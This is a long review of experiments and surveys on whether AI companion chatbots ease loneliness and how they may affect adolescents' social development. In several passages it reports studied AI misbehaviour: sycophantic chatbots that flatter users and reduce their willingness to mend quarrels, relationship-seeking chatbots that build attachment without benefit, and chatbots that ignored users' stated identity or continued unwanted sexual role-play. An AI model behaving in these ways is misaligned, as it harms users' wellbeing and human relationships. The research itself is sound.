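Feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage over the assistant than how competent people thought it was. But people rated the chatbot and their loneliness at the same time, after the chat, so someone who had cheered up for another reason might have rated the chatbot more kindly. The assistant was also colder than most chatbots people use. Its screen showed "Processing your request, please wait", while the companion's showed "Jessie is writing".

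Asking people about loneliness at the start might have led them to report an improvement, so the researchers asked another 713 adults only at the end. Those who had talked to the companion were still 11 points less lonely than those who had talked to the limited chatbot. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that neither distraction nor talking about oneself was enough to explain the benefit.

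### A week of daily chats

De Freitas and colleagues then had adults, aged 40 on average, chat with Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Jessie now ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier conversations. A comparison group only answered the loneliness questions each day. In the chat group, 314 people finished the week, as did 362 in the comparison group.

Loneliness fell after the chat on each of the seven days, from an average of 36.6 before to 30.7 after. Most of the relief was gone by the next day. The comparison group's average was between 33 and 37 on days two, three and five, so people who used the chatbot seem to have been no less lonely when they opened it than people who had no chatbot. Loneliness declined gradually over the week in both groups, perhaps because participants liked being asked every day how they were.

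In his 2026 review, De Freitas describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief". Short-term relief could still make a companion worth having. A student who feels very lonely every night might be glad of something that helps each time, even if she feels just as lonely the next evening.

### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

The experiment most relevant to whether AI can replace people compared a chatbot with a stranger. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC), including the two researchers who wrote the 12-month study of adults, recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many had just left their friends and families. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned the students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted a first-year student they did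 not know, another texted a chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote one sentence about their day.

Li's team designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listened, accepted the student's feelings and checked in on them. Li told Hepburn, in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, that Sam also remembered earlier conversations, so it could ask about a barbecue the student had mentioned days before. The human pairs only had to send each other at least one message a day, and could write whatever they liked.

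404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the change in loneliness for each group.

| Daily task | Fall in loneliness after two weeks |
|---|---|
| Texting another first-year student | About 9% |
| Texting the chatbot | About 2% |
| Writing one sentence about the day | About 2% |

A student who began with a loneliness score of 40 would therefore end at about 36 after texting a stranger, or 39 after texting Sam, the chatbot. Students in both texting groups sent about eight to ten messages a day, so the smaller drop with Sam was not due to less texting. Students did feel less negative after talking to Sam than after writing their sentence.

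Sam also seemed more caring than the human partners. Li's team had a language model rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam's messages contained more empathy than those of the human partners. The students, however, expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li thinks chatbot conversations may fall short because they give students less chance to support someone else, which makes people feel that they matter. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the researchers did not randomly vary how much support students gave. A fellow student can also offer things a chatbot cannot, such as an invitation to a game night with other people to meet.

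After the two weeks, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the pairs of strangers kept talking, compared with 14% of the students with Sam, the chatbot designed to be a perfect friend, and 3% of those who had been writing a daily sentence. Few experiments measure preference through what people do, as this one did. The difference is more striking because a pair can continue only if both students want to, although a message from a real person is also harder to ignore. Each student tried only one kind of partner, so nobody chose between the two.

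Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the human pairs had an advantage over Sam because they met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have helped them to trust each other. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with, so a chatbot had little loneliness to relieve. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that AI might be more useful to someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

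### Three weeks with Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University, tested Replika, a companion app that people can download. They randomly assigned 183 adults, aged 18 to 72, to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots to prove that they had done their task, and the 155 who finished the study did it on more than six days a week on average.

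The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. A large benefit or harm over three weeks is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed an effect as small as most in this field.

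After one and two weeks, the people with Replika did report a stronger desire to connect than those with word games (1.95 against 1.46 after one week, on a scale from 1 to 5), but the difference had gone by the end of the third week. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a wish to connect with other people, which would suggest that companions make people want more human company. But the questions were only about whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". A person might say yes because the chatbot had encouraged them to be sociable or because it had left them unsatisfied.

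Participants who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more human (a correlation of 0.40), for example by agreeing that it was conscious or could feel love. Those who saw it as more human reported a bigger, mostly good effect on their social lives and their relationships with family and friends (0.52). Loneliness at the start did not predict how human the chatbot seemed. Guingrich and Graziano think people who treat a chatbot like a person use the same social habits with it as with other people, so the experience is more likely to carry over to their human relationships.

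The experiment did not randomly assign people to see Replika as human. Those who did rated its effects as positive, but they did not do better on the study's 18-item questionnaire about their social lives. They may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaire missed, or their fondness for Replika may have led them to overrate its effects. A similar but weaker link appeared among people who played word games. Those who attributed more of a mind to the games also thought the games had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.33), which suggests that some people give high ratings to everything.

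Replika was also not especially hard to give up. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the experiment, 14 of the 65 respondents from the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 40 of 65 from the word-game group who had kept playing. Most people who try a companion at a researcher's request may not want one.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The largest experiment on ordinary ChatGPT use was a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults, with an average age of 40, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive, emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics ("Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life"), impersonal topics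 such as history, or anything they liked. This made nine groups, all of which used AI.

The paper's results come from four comparisons, which support very different conclusions.

| Comparison | Did chance decide who was in which group? | Loneliness | Time with other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice against text | Yes, with an adjustment for time spent chatting | Slightly lower with either voice (β = −0.04 and −0.03) | No significant difference |
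| Personal topics against free choice | Yes, with the same adjustment | Slightly higher with personal topics (β = 0.03) | No significant difference |
| The end against the start | No, everyone used ChatGPT | Slightly lower (β = −0.02) | Slightly less (β = −0.02) |
| More daily use against less | No, people chose how long to chat | Higher (β = 0.03) | Less (β = −0.05) |

ChatGPT may not have caused the fall in loneliness over the four weeks. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could have changed how lonely people felt and how much they socialised.

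News reports usually quote the last row, in which heavy users were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but an event during the month, such as a break-up, could have made someone both lonelier and keener to use the chatbot.

Even the results in the first two rows are less certain than they seem. People with a voice chatbot used it for longer (5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, against 4.4 with text), and the researchers compared people who had spent the same amount of time. This partly undoes the random assignment, because someone who typed for six minutes a day was unusually keen for the text group, while someone who talked for six minutes was typical of the engaging-voice group.

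Participants also averaged just over five minutes of use a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Nearly three-quarters had never used a companion app before the experiment. It therefore provides little evidence about a teenager who talks to a Character.AI character for two hours every evening.

### Companions that seek a relationship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hale and Summerfield (2025) varied by degrees how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. They used steering vectors, which are patterns added to a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait in its replies. Across trials with 3,534 participants, people exposed to the chatbots for four weeks saw no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

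The initial appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbots declined over the four weeks, while signs of attachment and people's intention to seek AI companionship in future both grew. The researchers describe this as a separation of liking from wanting. It could help explain why people keep returning to companions that do not make them less lonely, and it means that returning to a chatbot is not good evidence of enjoying it. A moderately relationship-seeking chatbot produced the most enjoyment and attachment, so a company that wanted attached users would have no reason to make its companion as relationship-seeking as possible.

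### Longer trials with students and adults

A five-week experiment had a more reassuring result. Guingrich and Graziano report that Chandra and colleagues randomly assigned 149 people either to talk to a chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day or to use AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

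The clearest evidence of a lasting benefit comes from a six-week randomised trial with students, reported by Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*. The trial tested Flourish, the wellbeing app whose replies to goodbyes contained no manipulation. According to De Freitas, a co-author, students with the app became less lonely than students without it and felt more connected to their university. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and De Freitas advises it and owns shares in it. The other three authors have no such ties and led recruitment and data collection. The comparison group received no app, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of joining any wellbeing programme.

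Severely lonely students may have more to gain. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 120 such students to either regular use of Replika or a control group. The Replika group followed a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings, getting help with their studies and completing psychological assessments. This is closer to guided support than to chatting with a companion, and the plan may have contributed as much as the chatbot did.

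### Two weeks without AI

Most experiments give people a chatbot, but *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested taking AI away. The study randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI for either 14 days or one day, and software blocked more than 30 AI assistants. Having the comparison group give up AI for one day made the two groups' experiences more alike at the start and gave people in that group less reason to drop out.

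Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. They also saw more people in person (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported. Their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the comparison group, although only 442 of the 625 answered the follow-up survey.

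These people were not using ChatGPT as a companion. 84% of them most often used it to get things done, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some wrote that, without AI, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Others said they had spent less time on their devices or felt more present in conversations. About 42% said their social lives had improved, and about as many noticed little or no change.

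Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI may displace human contact even when people don't use it for company. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain a lecture has no reason to message a classmate about it, and misses any conversation that might have followed. People could lose contact with others this way without preferring AI to them, so survey questions about preference would not detect it.

This is the best experimental evidence for displacement so far, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, so some may have made a special effort to see people because they thought that was the point of the experiment. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which left out people too attached to it to accept that offer. The effect on loneliness was no larger among people who used AI for more minutes a day, although simple displacement predicts that it would be. It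 was larger among those who had been using ChatGPT for longer, perhaps because they had built more of their routines around it.

### Why the results seem to conflict

The results seem to conflict in large part because researchers measured loneliness at different times. In the 15-minute and one-week experiments, people answered as soon as the chat ended. In the UBC experiment, they filled in the main questionnaire before the study and again on day 15. If chatting eased a boy's loneliness each night but it returned by morning, only the first kind of study would show a benefit. Li compares the chatbot to a "digital painkiller" that treats the symptom for a while.

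The comparison group matters just as much. In the 15-minute experiment, the companion beat sitting alone with one's thoughts by nearly 12 points and YouTube by less than four, but it did not beat a stranger. Headlines based on the first and last comparisons would seem to contradict each other, though both would be accurate. The most useful comparison is with what a person would otherwise have done. A companion might be a slight improvement for a teenager who would have watched videos alone, but a loss for one who would have rung a friend.

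Most participants in these experiments had not sought out a companion. Researchers assigned them to use a chatbot, and many stopped as soon as the study ended. The experiments may therefore underestimate both the comfort and the harm for people who choose a companion, such as a lonely 16-year-old who talks to the same character every night. Surveys, including the 12-month study, cover people who chose to use a chatbot, but unlike experiments, they cannot rule out a common cause of chatbot use and loneliness.

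Giving companions to children raises the ethical problem mentioned earlier. In the experiment with 11- to 15-year-olds, participants only read conversations, so it could not measure loneliness over time. Taking AI away, as Zhao and colleagues did, would be easier to justify, since teenagers who already use a companion would only have to stop for two weeks. Researchers would still need to be careful, because stopping could be riskier than continuing for someone who confides in nobody else.

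## What could a preference for AI do to social development?

No study has yet followed adolescents for long enough to show whether talking to AI changes how they learn to get on with people. The argument that it does harm starts from well-supported research on friendship, but its later steps rest mostly on short studies of adults. In one of these, people who used a flattering chatbot for three weeks became slightly less satisfied with their real conversations, though they spent as much time with others as before. The argument that it helps also has some experimental support, mostly from programs that researchers built to teach a skill. These programs correct the learner's mistakes, which ordinary AI companions seldom do.

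### What adolescents learn from one another

Between the ages of about 10 and 24, people turn from their families towards their peers. According to *A daily diary study on adolescents' mood, empathy, and prosocial behavior*, they spend more time with people their own age, care more about being accepted or rejected, and get better at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Friends are also equals. A parent will usually forgive a child, but a friend can leave, so a friendship lasts only if both people work at it.

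Suppose Leila, the invented sixteen-year-old, finds out that her best friend has repeated something Leila told her in confidence. At lunch she has to judge from her friend's face whether the friend feels guilty. When Leila says she is hurt, her friend answers that Leila has been ignoring her messages for weeks, and Leila has to decide whether that is fair while she is still angry. They may not speak for three days, and then one of them has to risk an apology that the other could refuse. If Leila complains to an AI companion instead, she will probably get sympathy within seconds, and nobody will bring up the unanswered messages.

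Psychologists often call friendship a training ground for later relationships. The best-supported part of this idea is that good friendships tend to come before good romances. *Personality Effects on Romantic Relationship Quality through Friendship Quality* summarises several studies that followed young people for four to seven years. Those who had more support from friends at 15 and 17 had more support from their partners at 21, and those who resolved conflicts well with friends at 16 were more committed and less hostile in their romances as young adults. *Children will Love Like You Do* found that friendships also predicted the quality of romantic relationships a year later in two groups of adolescents (164 and 272 people).

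These links are weak to moderate, and temperament could explain part of them, since an easy-going girl may do well with both friends and boyfriends. Families matter too. In *Testing an intergenerational cascade model of adolescent family and individual functioning*, a warm family climate went with less relationship violence, but not with better problem-solving. Adolescents who were better at solving social problems handled disagreements with a partner better later on, but were no less likely to be in a violent relationship.

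It is less certain that adolescents learn to handle conflict by quarrelling. The studies measured how well they handled conflicts, not how many they had been through, and a boy who rarely falls out with anyone might be as skilled as one who argues every week. Similarly, adolescents are clearly more sensitive to rejection than children are, but that does not show that they learn to bear it through repeated experience. The argument about AI depends on these less certain points, because its premise is that adolescents who avoid difficult moments will fail to learn from them.

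### The argument for harm

The psychologist Thao Ha and her colleagues at Arizona State University made this argument in a paper in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. EducationHQ gives its title as *How interactional AI may alter adolescent relational learning and mental health*. Two of Ha's four co-authors were high school students, aged 16 and 17, on the team's youth advisory board. The paper identifies two main risks, which Arizona State University describes in *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*.

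One possible effect is "relational displacement", in which adolescents talk to AI when they would otherwise have talked to a person. Teenagers who met the researchers gave examples such as asking a chatbot for validation after an argument with a partner, or for help with homework instead of messaging a classmate. The other is "maladaptive relational learning", in which adolescents come to expect friends and partners to respond as quickly and approvingly as a chatbot does. Ha and her colleagues think this could leave adolescents more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems.

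The paper is an argument informed by teenagers' accounts, despite what the university's headline suggests. The researchers call for studies of how AI affects development over time.

*Artificial Intelligence Connectedness*, a theoretical paper, proposes a feedback loop. Long experience of companionship without conflict could lead adolescents to see unconditional acceptance as normal, and when friends and family fall short of it, they may withdraw and rely on AI even more. The paper attributes this risk to commercial design as well as the user's habits, and limits it to long-term, exclusive reliance. Few teenagers rely on AI this way today, since only 6% of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey spent more time with AI than with friends.

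### Does AI make people less willing to mend a quarrel?

AI companions do not always give in to their users. Most of the young adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed had been in conflict with their companions, sometimes because the companion forgot things. But a companion has no needs of its own that compete with the user's, and the user can delete the argument, so these conflicts probably teach patience with software more than compromise.

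The closest evidence concerns advice about conflicts with other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), adults who discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot were 10% less willing to take steps to repair it than those who used a less flattering one. The difference was 28% when people only read a hypothetical chat. This may be because the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

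In a later experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. One conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The earlier results may have been more worrying because blame and willingness to apologise are different things, or because the less flattering chatbot in that experiment more often raised the other person's view, while the neutral chatbot in this one took no side. Both experiments measured attitudes just after a conversation, so neither shows whether people went on to apologise or got worse at apologising.

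### Does AI raise what people expect of each other?

Expectations can carry over from one relationship to another. *The future is present in the past*, a meta-analysis, explains that adolescents form mental models of relationships with their parents and then apply them to friends and partners. An AI companion could in principle shape such a model too, and some of the emerging adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed measured human partners against their AI.

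The best test of this is the main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, often about something unwise they were considering, such as neglecting their sleep. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

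Satisfaction seems to have dropped because people compared human company with the chatbot. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group this gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. People did not feel significantly less understood by those around them, so human company seems to have lost some of its advantage over the chatbot without getting worse.

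The researchers had planned to analyse satisfaction only as an exploratory outcome, so this result is more likely to be a fluke than one they had predicted. Companions usually remember past conversations, which these chatbots did not, so a companion might have a stronger effect. However, the flattering chatbot's effect on where people wanted to go for advice appeared early and then held steady for the rest of the three weeks. Nobody has run this experiment with adolescents, whose expectations of friendship may be easier to change.

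### Does AI take time away from people?

Evidence is mixed on whether chatbots reduce the time people spend with others. In the three-week experiment, people with the flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one. But participants had only four conversations a week, and both groups had a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about someone who chats all evening. Among the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, heavy users saw less of other people in person, though loneliness could have caused both. In the randomised trial by Zhao and colleagues, adults who gave up AI for two weeks saw slightly more of other people.

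Chatbots may also shorten people's conversations with each other without reducing the time they spend together. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 adults to discuss a personal problem with a flattering or neutral chatbot, then to imagine discussing it with someone close to them. Those who used the flattering chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Survey questions about hours spent together would not detect this change.

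### Who might gain

Ha and her colleagues do not want to keep teenagers away from AI altogether. They expect it to help most where other support is hard to reach, such as among rural, disabled or LGBTQ+ teenagers and those without access to counselling. A companion cannot displace many conversations with people for a teenager who has nobody to talk to.

Young people can also use a companion to try out an identity. A teenager who is unsure of their gender could use a new name with a character and notice how it feels, without anyone at school hearing about it. In Reddit posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues, users who were probably teenagers described exploring identity in this way and rehearsing relationships. They also described companions replacing people and disrupting school. The researchers point to earlier work in which chatbots ignored a user's stated identity or continued romantic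 or sexual role-play that the user did not want. Having their stated identity ignored could be especially hurtful for a gender-diverse teenager looking for acceptance.

There is little evidence on how gender-diverse users fare over time. In Zhang and colleagues' study of adults on Character.AI, non-binary users' odds of still using the chatbots a year later were about a third of women's, and they confided in the chatbots less. They may have found the chatbots disappointing or found people to talk to. Either way, the result does not suggest that non-binary users were unusually likely to become dependent on companions.

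Researchers who build conversation programs for autistic people distinguish practice from friendship. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults* mentions a concern that autistic adults may trust chatbots very readily and become more isolated. Koegel, Ponder and colleagues therefore designed their chatbot, Noora, so that users could not choose the subject. In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, Lynn Koegel said her team was not trying to make AI "a friend or a companion" but to make conversation with people easier.

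### How many teenagers use what they practise

In Robb and Mann's Common Sense Media survey, 39% of the 758 companion users said they had used skills in real life that they had practised with AI. Girls (45%) were more likely than boys (34%) to say so. The most common skill was starting conversations (18%), followed by giving advice (14%) and expressing emotions (13%). Sixty percent said they did not use companions to practise social skills.

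Together, these two groups make up 99% of users, but the question had no answer for someone who had practised a skill and not used it, such as a girl who rehearsed an apology but never made it. The 39% therefore cannot show how often people who practise a skill go on to use it.

The 39% figure may also overstate how many teenagers practise deliberately. It represents about 296 users, but in another question 18% of the whole sample, or about 190 teenagers, said they used companions for conversation or social practice. Some of the other hundred or so may have picked up a way of giving advice without thinking of it as practice, while others may have ticked a skill they already had.

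Only 11% of users, about 83 teenagers, said they had used what they practised with AI to apologise or resolve a conflict. These skills matter most to the argument that AI companions harm social development. If the answers are accurate, a few teenagers are using AI to prepare for situations that critics fear it lets them avoid.

### Does practice with AI carry over to people?

To find out whether practice with AI works, researchers need to compare people who practised with people who did not, and test both groups with a human being. In Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025), Koegel said that much research shows autistic students improving at a program but "doesn't show that it generalizes to real life". Her team's trial of Noora included a test with a person, as did *Rehearsal* (2023), an experiment on handling conflict. *Practicing with language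 models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that compared practice with and without feedback, but tested people only with AI.

| Experiment | Who took part | Practice | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koegel and colleagues | 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 | Four weeks of replying to statements such as "My current job is too stressful", with corrections | A 20-minute video call with a person | Empathetic replies rose from 17% to 51%, and from 29% to 31% on the waiting list |
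| *Rehearsal* | 40 adults | Up to 25 minutes of training, with or without simulated quarrels and feedback | A text argument with a researcher | Simulated quarrels roughly doubled cooperative tactics and cut competitive ones by 67% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 adults | Three short chats comforting an AI character, with or without coaching | The later chats with AI characters | 21.6% clearly improved with AI coaching, and 2.9% without any |

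The Noora trial is the only one of these to include adolescents, and it shows the clearest transfer to conversation. However, a technical fault led the researchers to replace the first ten people assigned to Noora with new participants matched to people on the waiting list, so two-thirds of the 15 Noora users do not seem to have been assigned at random. The Noora group also started lower than the waiting-list group, which left it more room to improve. The test was much easier than comforting a friend who is crying at a party, because the person on the call was a specialist who made remarks that invited sympathy, and "Oh no!" counted as a good reply to bad news. The trial's registration, Stanford University's *Improving Social Communication in Individuals With ASD Using AI*, lists a planned 540 participants, and recruitment is continuing, so firmer results may follow.

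*Rehearsal* comes closer to testing the skill that Ha and her colleagues worry about. The researcher who argued with participants did not know which training each had received, which reduces the risk of bias. But the argument took place by text with a stranger, straight after practice, so the experiment cannot show whether participants later argued better with people they knew.

Its developers also found that GPT-4, when simply asked to act out a conflict, became agreeable too quickly, even if the user had done nothing to resolve the matter. It gave way at realistic moments only after they made it plan its tactics and score how close the two sides were to a solution. Newer models may be better at keeping up a conflict, but a company that wants users to enjoy its companion still has little reason to make it do so.

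Feedback mattered in the third experiment, where participants comforted an AI character who had, for example, lost a job. Many felt empathy but expressed it badly, for instance by giving unrequested advice. They learned almost nothing from three conversations without feedback. Two short videos helped slightly (9.0% of viewers clearly improved), and an AI coach that commented on each person's own messages helped more. However, in *FaciliTrain* (2026), a controlled pilot on leading group discussions, people who practised by themselves learned the techniques about as well as those with AI feedback.

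Teenagers can practise conversation with a companion app, but unless they ask for feedback, it rarely tells them that a joke was unkind or that they have talked about themselves for an hour. These experiments therefore support using AI as a coach, but provide little evidence for using it as a friend. The closest test of ordinary companion use, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no improvement in people's social lives after three weeks with Replika. De Freitas, who argues for companions, likewise calls the evidence that they improve the rest of people's lives the most tentative part of his case.

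### Lessons from television, games and social media

Adults have worried before that a new medium would spoil children's social lives, and for most children the measured effects were small. *Television in the Lives of Our Children* (Schramm, Lyle and Parker, 1961) concluded that most television was probably neither very harmful nor very beneficial to most children. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) found no link between violent games and aggression among about 1,000 British teenagers. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their wellbeing, or a correlation of about −0.06.

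The average effect can be small even if some teenagers become much happier and others much unhappier. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, questioned 63 adolescents several times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better and 10% worse, while the rest felt no different. Researchers therefore need to find out who is in the 10%, which they cannot do from averages alone.

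AI companions might follow the same pattern, with most users unaffected and a few badly harmed. It is hard to tell from the findings so far who those few would be. Ibrahim and colleagues thought flattery might affect people with weaker social networks more, but it did not.

The comparison with older media also has limits. A television programme is the same for everyone and cannot respond to the viewer. Social media mostly connects people to other people, so a teenager using it still has to deal with friends who disagree or fail to reply. An AI companion adapts to one user and takes over part of what a friend does, such as listening to a secret or reacting to a joke. If companions affect social skills, they could do so more directly than television did, for better or worse. Hours of use, already a crude measure in the study of social media, would be even cruder for companions, because a young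 person could spend an hour with one practising social skills or avoiding other people.

University of Oxford (2025) reports that scientists at the Oxford Internet Institute want a shared framework for studying young people and AI. One of them, Karen Mansfield, warns that without such a framework, policy will lag behind the technology, as it did with social media. Hopelab's *We still have time* describes a review of all 82 peer-reviewed studies of adolescents and AI published between 2020 and 2025. Most were about education. Fewer than 15% dealt with mental health, fewer still looked at companionship or social development, and none examined the developing brain.

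### The study that could settle it

A decisive study would follow children from about age 11, before most of them have an AI companion, until they have had their first serious relationships. Researchers would log the children's AI use instead of relying on their memory, and would distinguish between homework, practice, role-play and comfort. Every year they would also observe each child with a close friend, for example by filming the two discussing a disagreement. Observers who did not know how much either child used AI would rate how well the two listened, compromised and made up. Classmates could name their own friends, which would show whether the children's friendships were mutual.

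A study of whether AI companions affect adolescents' social skills would have to be large. Suppose 13% of the adolescents used a companion daily, as in Robb and Mann's survey, and the true difference in skill between them and the rest was 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the drop in satisfaction among adults. Researchers would need complete results from about 1,700 adolescents to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 63% dropped out, as in the study of Character.AI users, they would have to recruit about 4,700.

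Even this would not fully separate the effects of AI from those of the circumstances that lead children to use it. Adding an experiment would help. Researchers could pay a random half of the companion users to stop for a month each year, or randomly give some of them a version that corrects and disagrees with them, and then check whether the groups handled disagreements with friends differently.

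This research faces serious practical obstacles. Researchers who can read a child's chats will sometimes find talk of suicide or abuse and will have to act on it, so they cannot promise the secrecy that draws many teenagers to AI. Teenagers with the most to hide may refuse to take part, or may confide less in the AI once they know that someone is reading. Parents would have to consent, as would the friends and partners the researchers film. Companies hold the most complete records and can refuse to share them. Teenagers who get around age limits may also hide their use.

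Companion apps also change faster than children develop. A five-year study begun in 2026 would report on companions that no longer existed, and Hopelab quotes a researcher whose work was "already outdated and still under review". Studying what companions do, such as whether they disagree, remember or plead, would help the results stay relevant as the apps change.

Ha is leading the ongoing study that comes closest to this design. According to Arizona State University, her team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners, with funding from the US National Institute of Mental Health. The researchers will follow them for 18 months and collect data from their mobile devices to learn when digital contact helps or harms their relationships, mental health and schoolwork. Including both partners is a strength because the researchers can compare their accounts of a quarrel.

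However, the study covers digital technology in general, and if 13% of its 300 adolescents used companions every day, that would be only about 40 people. Because all participants have a partner at the start, it will also miss teenagers who turned to a companion and never began a relationship with a person. The University of North Carolina's planned study of children and digital risks may include some of these teenagers.
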